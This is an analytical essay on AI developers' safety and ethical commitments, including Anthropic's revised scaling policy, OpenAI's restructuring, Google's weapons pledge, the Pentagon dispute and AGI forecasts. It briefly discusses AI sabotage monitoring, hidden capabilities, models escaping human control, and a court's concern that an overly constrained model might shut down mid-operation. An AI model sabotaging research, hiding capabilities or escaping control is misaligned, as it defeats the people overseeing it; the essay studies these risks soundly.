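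Anthropic had made a promise that it might be able to keep only by stopping indefinitely. It could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it argued that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it now says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

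Anthropic replaced the old promise with several things, including a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, such as the jailbreak-finding goal it met in October. The company calls these goals "not hard commitments", but it promises to report whether it has achieved them.

The other new duties are easier to break and therefore easier to check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, presents its argument on misalignment as numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. At least 200 employees must receive each report without redactions. If a report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves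 out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, at least one independent reviewer must see the private version and publish comments on it. Another outsider checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. These duties don't require the company to stop, but they do require it to give reasons that others can examine if it goes ahead.

Anthropic has published four amendments since. Version 3.1 clarified the research threshold. Version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. Version 3.3 introduced the new biology threshold, and version 3.4 revised the research threshold again. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

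### What is left of the promise to delay

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the pause commitment. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that reach the automated-research threshold, and what Anthropic must do depends on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
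- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match their overall level of protection or better it, and delay until it can.
- If a close competitor is careless, it has not promised to delay.
- If it can't tell, it will use its best judgment.

Anthropic also promises that if a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to copy it, though it will not necessarily delay to do so.

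People who worry about an AI race are mostly thinking of a close and careless competitor. This case is also quite likely, because one such company is enough to remove the duty to match the others. OpenAI's promise holds unless it can confirm that a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic's takes effect only if it has good evidence that its rivals are behaving well or are far behind. So only OpenAI is bound when nobody knows what the rivals are doing.

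If Anthropic goes ahead largely because others already create similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The company must also explain how it compares with its competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. But the approval would still come from Anthropic's own governing bodies.

### The automated-research threshold in November 2026

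*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had reached the automated-research threshold, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up the work of building more capable AI.

A model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic did not think its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to that. The other way to reach the threshold is for the pace of progress to double, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the doubling seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so models gain a factor of nine. At double the pace, they would make two years' gains in one, a factor of 81 (nine times nine).

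Under version 3.4, AI could do much of the work without crossing this line. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI doing research restored it. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is also higher than a doubling. It requires either a research agent better than any human scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

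Anthropic based its finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast has an advantage, because an acceleration can be measured only after the research behind it has happened. But it also makes the finding hard to check. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on the forecasts.

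METR had seen much of the private evidence for an earlier date. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and Zinner relates that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. An outside reviewer with real access could thus test a company's judgment against the company's own data, a check that the old pause promise had not provided for.

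The finding triggered Anthropic's plans for this stage, which include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage or other trouble, but it did not oblige the company to halt. Because Anthropic expected to build a highly capable model, it might also have had to delay if it had clear evidence of a large lead. It could hardly have had such evidence while OpenAI was reporting rapid automation of its own research. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would probably have required Anthropic either to have safeguards beyond ASL-3, which it had never fully defined, or to halt until it did. Removing the old promise therefore mattered within nine months, even though Anthropic then chose to hold back some of its work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports one part of that decision,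 a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

### The argument from rivals

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is an argument that any frontier developer could use:

1. If a careful company stops, its rivals will carry on.
2. A company that stops falls behind, and loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence others.
3. So its stopping makes the world no safer, and perhaps less safe.
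4. So it should not promise to stop by itself.

The first premise is a forecast. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. At the time, OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical was in force, and Meta had published one too. The forecast also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's hope for a race to the top. The company credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and if rivals follow its example in making promises, they may also follow it in removing them.

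Anthropic can reply that publishing a framework requires far less sacrifice than halting, so rivals who copied the document would not necessarily copy the halt. This is a good reply, but it also makes the promises that rivals have published less valuable. And it doesn't settle whether rivals would stop if they had reason to think that everyone else would. Anthropic tries to address this in its appendix. The weakness of its approach is that if every company waits for strong evidence that all the others are being careful, and nobody can supply it, then no company is bound to stop, including those that would have been glad to.

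The second premise is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. A company that pauses for six weeks to repair its safeguards doesn't lose its researchers or its place in policy debates. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The reply is that time matters more when AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead can grow. But Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, a drawback the argument leaves out.

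Even if both premises are true, the conclusion that the world is no safer also depends on an assumption about the size of the effects. In a simplified example, two companies could each cause a catastrophe independently of the other. The careful company's model carries a 1% risk and its rival's carries 5%, so the combined risk is 5.95%. If the careful company stops, its own 1% disappears, and the world becomes less safe only if the loss of its influence raises the rival's risk above 5.95%, which is easy to imagine. But if the careful company's model lacks the safeguards it needs and carries a 10% risk, the combined risk is 14.5%, and the rival's risk would have to nearly triple before stopping did harm. The argument is therefore weakest when the company's own model is dangerous and unprotected, which is the case the pause promise covered.

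The argument from rivals is strong when the danger is misuse, but much weaker when the danger is that a model escapes human control. A terrorist who can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second source, so a company that holds its own model back prevents little harm. But a second uncontrolled model adds another chance of disaster, whatever the first one does.

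A halt could also change what other people believe. Anthropic once hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and it was disappointed, partly because its evidence was ambiguous. But it had relied on test results and safeguards, and had never tried a long and expensive halt. If a leading company gave up months of revenue because it considered its own model too dangerous, it would show that it took the danger seriously in a way that test results alone can't. Anthropic could answer that governments might ignore a halt too, and that by then it would have given up its place at the frontier.

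The step from the third claim to the fourth is the easiest to dispute. If the worry is a reckless rival, a company can keep its promise and add a release clause for that case, as OpenAI did and as Anthropic had done in 2024. But a release clause can't solve the problem of safeguards that no single company is able to build. A company that expects to face that problem has to choose between promising to stop, perhaps for many years, and making no general promise, and Anthropic openly chose to make none.

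The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, calls this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic defends the change by saying it came before the company reached the higher levels, when it could still revise the policy candidly. The dates only partly support this. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a lower threshold for automated research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company could therefore already foresee reaching the point where the old promise would be hardest to keep, though it had not yet done so.

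## Ethical commitments: who benefits, which uses are refused, who decides

Ethical commitments are promises about who gains from AI, which uses a company will refuse, and who has the final say. Unlike safety frameworks, they would matter even if engineers could make AI models perfectly safe. A model that always did what its owner wanted, and never helped a terrorist, could still enrich a few shareholders enormously, help a government watch its whole population, or take over decisions that people ought to make for themselves.

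### Benefit to all of humanity

OpenAI promises in its Charter to use any influence it has over AGI's deployment to make AGI serve "the benefit of all", and not to enable uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must.

The Charter contains no measure of benefit, so it is hard to say what would break this promise. Suppose OpenAI builds AGI and sells it at a price that large companies can afford and most people can't, and medicines become cheaper everywhere as a result. OpenAI has kept its word if "benefit" means that nearly everyone ends up better off than they would have been without AGI, but it has probably broken it if "benefit" means that people share the gains widely, because most of the money went to shareholders and early customers. Few cases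 are as clear as selling AGI to a single government that used it to dominate the others, which would break the promise under either definition.

OpenAI used to back the promise with firmer arrangements. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, quotes the nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation, under which the organization was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The nonprofit controlled the commercial subsidiary that investors funded and had a right to all profits above a cap. OpenAI had also stated that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI was keeping to those terms.

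On 28 October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its for-profit subsidiary as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer wrote with other critics, compares OpenAI's structure before and after the change. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It lost its right to profits above the cap and its claim to govern AGI. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which had excluded AGI, now includes it and runs to 2032.

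Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money depends on how well OpenAI does. OpenAI has not disclosed its old profit caps, but suppose they would have let investors take out $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old rules, compared with $130 billion under the new ones. If it were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules, compared with only $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The break-even point is about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit also holds a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many. Leaving the warrant aside, the nonprofit is better off under the new rules if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse off if AGI makes its owner extremely rich, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

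OpenAI's best defense is that a right to govern AGI helps nobody if the company can't raise the money to build it. OpenAI anticipated a need for "substantial resources" in its Charter. The nonprofit's stake is also far larger than the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025, although it is better understood as payment for what the nonprofit gave up than as a gift. Whitmer accepts that the outcome is much better than OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company. He still calls the outcome "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

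The restructuring protected OpenAI's safety promises better than its ethical ones. The new company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety and security, but they don't have to on anything else, including what AGI costs and who can buy it. The requirement would therefore not cover a decision to sell AGI only to the highest bidders unless someone could show that the decision was unsafe.

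The Foundation also announced that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "technical solutions to AI resilience". This commitment is more precise than the Charter because it specifies a sum and two purposes, so spending the money on anything else would break it. But it set no deadline, so the Foundation could spend $500 million a year for 50 years and still keep its promise.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

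A promise to refuse certain uses is easier to check. In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles followed protests by thousands of employees against Google's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

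The pledge had gaps. A cloud-computing service that an army uses to choose targets does not have injury as its main purpose, and governments disagree about what the norms on surveillance are. But a contract to build targeting software for an armed drone would plainly have broken the pledge.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

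On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI uses it would refuse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with promises to maintain human oversight, respect widely accepted principles of international law, and proceed where it judges that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under this wording, Google could accept the drone contract if it thought the benefits were large enough.

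Google had reserved the right to adapt its approach, and it changed the text openly, so it did not strictly break the pledge. The argument about democracies is serious, since an authoritarian government is unlikely to give up AI weapons because Google refuses to build them. But it supports arming democracies and hardly applies to surveillance, which Google dropped from its list of refused uses at the same time.

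### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic had similar limits, but they were in its terms for military customers. The fullest account of what happened to those limits is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

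In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. He threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

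Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

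Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled in August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable because an "overly constrained" model might shut down in the middle of an operation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit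 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that it probably would.

Besides citing the risk of a sudden shutdown, the government argues that in a democracy, elected leaders and the law decide what an army may do, and that a company that forbids a lawful use is putting its own judgment in place of theirs. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". As an example of this uncertainty, the department's negotiator told the court that, under one of Anthropic's offers, officials would have had to phone the company in real time to get an exception.

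Anthropic responds that surveillance law is out of date. Officials can lawfully buy data on where Americans go and what they read online, and legislators tolerated this when nobody had the staff to sift through it. AI could combine the data into a profile of every citizen, so a "lawful use" standard no longer rules out what people once assumed it did. Anthropic wasn't stopping the department from using another supplier, and its offer to help with the move makes it hard to see the refusal as a claim to a veto.

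The refusal on weapons is only partly an ethical commitment. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a safety argument that would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. In a CBS interview the same month, he accepted that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The objection to mass surveillance would instead grow stronger with more capable models, because they would make the surveillance worse.

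The two refusals may not have changed what the military can do. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of his other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". According to MeriTalk, the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology by June.

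### Whether to hand decisions to AI

The Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed about which people should decide, but in November 2026 AI executives began arguing in public about whether people should always decide. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, but it also quotes Amodei on the record. In February he had told the New York Times that where lives and safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

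Supporters of handing such decisions to AI often start from self-driving cars. They argue that once there is statistical evidence that a car drives more safely than a person, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and they see no reason why medicine or disaster prevention should be different. Critics reply that each step makes the next one easier, until people have given up control of their society without choosing to. Wang, of Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

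Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

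His distinction explains most of those remarks, since driving is a task even when lives depend on it. It fits the 2024 essay less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei presented that economy as one possibility, and suggested that the AI's choices could derive from human values.

The line between a task and government is also hard to draw. A city might let AI time its traffic lights, then dispatch its ambulances, then choose which district gets a new hospital. The last decision is political, but each step looks like a small extension of the one before. A better test may be whether elected officials set the aim and can take the decision back. The city passes if its council can reject the AI's choice of district, but a council that no longer understands the reasons for that choice may never dare to reject it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro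 also quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science.

In this dispute, the executives mostly stated their values. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Anthropic's spokesperson could at least point to the company's practice of training Claude not to undermine human oversight. OpenAI's leaders came closer to a promise on 30 November, when they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A firmer commitment would name a product and a limit, such as "we will not sell a system that decides welfare claims unless an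 official can overturn every decision".

### Precise promises cost more

Anthropic's two refusals are the most precisely worded of these commitments, and the only ones that have clearly cost a company a great deal. Refusing put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk, and Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions the government threatened in response could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made that estimate while trying to persuade a court that it had suffered serious harm, and Lin's injunction prevented some of the damage. Anthropic still went public in November.

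Much of the harm to Anthropic may have come from refusing in public. Lin thought that Anthropic's criticism in the press had provoked the government to punish it, and that the government would plausibly have made a quiet deal with the company once it had done so. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. If Lin is right, a company can refuse a use without much harm to itself as long as it keeps the disagreement private, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept its word.

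The cost of OpenAI's promise of benefit is harder to estimate. The nonprofit's stake leaves the other shareholders with 74% of the company, but the nonprofit had controlled the whole business and gave up valuable rights in exchange for that stake. Promises to keep people in charge have no known cost so far, since no company has reported turning down a sale because of one.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Defense Department's demands if the appeals court's decision stands. Other developers can avoid this risk by accepting all lawful uses from the start, or by wording their limits so loosely that they never restrict a customer.

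## How company leaders say when AGI will arrive

Some promises apply only when AGI is near. In its Charter, OpenAI suggests that its offer to assist a rival might typically take effect once there is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Anyone applying this clause has to know what counts as success and how likely it is within two years. Company leaders often talk about when AGI will arrive, but they seldom both define it and give a probability.

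### The parts of a complete statement

A timeline statement is a public claim about when AGI or a similar capability will arrive, or about how uncertain the timing is. A complete statement includes an event, a date, a probability and the conditions it assumes. An invented example is "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI system will do any accountant's job for less than an accountant's salary, provided that no government restricts training and the chip factories in Taiwan keep running."

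If no such system exists when 2030 begins, the forecaster wasn't necessarily wrong, since they gave that outcome a 40% chance. But about 12 in every 20 forecasts made at 60% should come true, so others can judge the accuracy of a forecaster who makes enough of them. If a government restricts training, the forecast no longer applies.

A statement about when AGI will arrive is easiest to check when it includes a clear event, a date, odds and conditions, and each omission makes it harder to check. If the event is unclear, people can argue about whether it has happened. A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong, and "could" might mean 5% or 80% if the speaker gives no odds. A speaker who states no conditions in advance can later blame a missed forecast on any surprise.

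Real statements come in several forms:

- Point date: Musk predicted "full AGI" by 2029.
- Range: Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.
- Odds: In July 2025, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within five years.
- Hedge: In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successors by itself.
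- Company target: OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which The Decoder covered when the company announced it in 2025.
- Change of subject: In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

Hassabis's range sounds more precise than his odds but is less informative, because it doesn't include a probability. He might have been 90% sure of "two to three years", or it might just have been his best guess. Amodei's hedge gives only the early end of a range, so it would be correct whether the event came in 2027, in 2040 or never. A target describes what a company is working towards, not how likely it is to get there. Altman said OpenAI might "totally fail" at its 2028 goal.

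Definitions of AGI differ so much that changing the subject can be reasonable if the speaker offers something more definite. Altman has sometimes done this. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) gave no date for AGI, but predicted that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that can do real-world tasks. The prediction for 2026 came true. For example, GPT-6 Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

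### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table lists odds as missing if the speaker used only a word such as "probably".

| Speaker and date | Event and timing | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | AI better than experts in most fields, "conceivable" within ten years | Odds, conditions |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days", perhaps longer | Odds, conditions |
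| Altman, January 2025 | AGI, probably before the presidential term ends in January 2029 | Odds, conditions |
| Altman, September 2025 | "Extraordinarily capable models" by 2030 | A clear event, odds, conditions |
| Altman, early 2026 | "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | A definition |
| Altman, July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | A definition |
| Altman, August 2026 | An AGI-level system inside OpenAI, possibly by the end of 2026 | Odds, conditions |
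| Altman, December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | A definition, a date, odds, conditions |
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, possibly in two or three years | Odds |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI, as early as 2026 but possibly much later | Odds, a latest date, conditions |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks, within two to three years | Odds, conditions |
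| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 90% within ten years and about 50% within one to three | Very little |
| Amodei, mid-2026 | Powerful AI, likely if existing trends hold for a year or two | Odds |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | AGI in a few years, "maybe within a decade" | Odds, conditions |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | Odds, conditions |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Odds, conditions |
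| Hassabis, July 2025 | AGI, 50% within five years | Conditions |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI around 2030, give or take a year | Odds, conditions |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Odds, conditions |
| Musk, July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | Odds, conditions |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Odds, conditions |
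| Musk, October 2025 | AGI from xAI's planned Grok 5 model, 10% "and rising" | A definition, a date |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or of 2027 at the latest | Odds, conditions |
| Zuckerberg, January 2024 | Meta aims to build general intelligence | A definition, a date, odds, conditions |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Superintelligence is "now in sight" | A date, odds, conditions |

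Amodei came closest to a complete statement in February 2026, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He gave odds for two periods and listed things that could prove him wrong, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gave no odds but wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed tendency of AI to improve as developers use more computing power.

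In calendar terms, Amodei's forecast has stayed roughly the same, while Hassabis's has recently moved earlier. Amodei's two to three years from January 2025 pointed to 2027 or early 2028, as did his mid-2026 essay. InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quoted Hassabis in June 2026 as expecting AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year. By October his window ran from late 2028 to late 2029. He had previously moved the other way, giving a longer window in March 2025 than in January, though Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of Hassabis's earlier figures.

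Musk's dates have slipped. In April 2024 he expected AI to surpass the smartest person by April 2026 at the latest, but in January 2026 he said it could take until the end of 2027. Zuckerberg rarely gives dates. In September 2025 he said Meta would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be unprepared if superintelligence took three years instead of five, but he was explaining how he plans under uncertainty, not making a forecast.

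Altman's statements are the hardest to turn into a date. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025). He also suggested that AGI might arrive within the presidential term, according to Longterm Wiki. By September he was instead talking about "extraordinarily capable models" in an interview (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Early in 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs (*Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). In August he thought OpenAI could have an AGI-level system in-house by the end of the year, according to the Ukrainian newspaper *Dzerkalo Tyzhnia* (2026).

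Altman has also commented on the timing of "the singularity", a term even less well defined than AGI. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) reports that in December he said the world was "on the eve" of it, which taken literally means it had not yet begun.

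The reporters define "singularity" in three ways. ABC News defines it as the point at which AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as AI surpassing humans, and cites an expert who did not think the attack on Hugging Face proved that it had arrived. Sanders describes it as AI advancing too fast for people to control or understand. Altman's July remark is easiest to defend under the ABC News definition, because AI was already doing part of OpenAI's research. His December remark fits Sanders's definition better, because he was calling for limits that would keep AI understandable. He also said that once models are much smarter than people, it is "hard to have a strong intuition" about what they can do and how quickly.

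### What "50% within four years" means for next year

A forecast for one period has consequences for shorter periods. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within four years, and the same chance, *p*, of arriving in each year if it hasn't already. The chance of four years without AGI is then (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives 1 − *p* ≈ 0.841, so *p* is about 16%. (Dividing 50% by four gives 12.5%, which is too low because *p* applies only in years when AGI hasn't already arrived.) The chance of AGI within two years is 1 − 0.841², or about 29%, so this forecaster would not consider the better-than-even chance in OpenAI's Charter to have been reached.

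But if AI is speeding up AI research, the yearly chance should rise. The table compares a constant chance with one that starts at 6.25% and goes up by the same amount every year.

| Year | Constant: chance in that year | Constant: chance so far | Rising: chance in that year | Rising: chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 6.25% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 29% | 12.5% | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 41% | 18.75% | 33% |
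| 4 | 16% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Both forecasters would say "50% within four years", but one thinks AGI within two years is much likelier than the other does.

They should also react differently if two years pass without AGI. With a constant chance, the forecaster can still say "50% within four years", although that date is now two years later than before. With the rising chance, the 50% point is now only a little over two and a half years away. So a leader who repeats the same window every year may be consistent, but not if they also say that progress is accelerating and AGI is becoming more likely each year.

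Amodei's two figures pass this kind of test. A 90% chance within ten years implies about 21% a year if the yearly chance is constant, which gives almost exactly 50% within three years. If he meant 50% within two years, the yearly chance would have to start at about 29% and then drop to about 18%. A drop would also make sense, because if powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, something unexpected is probably delaying it.

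### Forecasts from outside the companies

Outside forecasters tend to be more specific than company leaders. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines its events by what a company would choose to do. The main event in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. On 10 November, all the authors thought this would likely happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

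Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, had put the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% under even its most aggressive model.

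These forecasts have been no more stable than the executives'. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding, the date by which he thinks it has a 50% chance of having happened, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The sharp revision came three months later. The group's methods still give dates more than a year apart, from February 2027 to mid-2028. But because the group had published odds, it could show how badly its model had missed, which is impossible with a phrase as vague as "in sight".

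Even a careful forecast can lose its details as it spreads. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) led many readers to think that its authors expected AGI in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been the most likely year but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median, which is the year when the total chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50%. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 5% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over many later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029.

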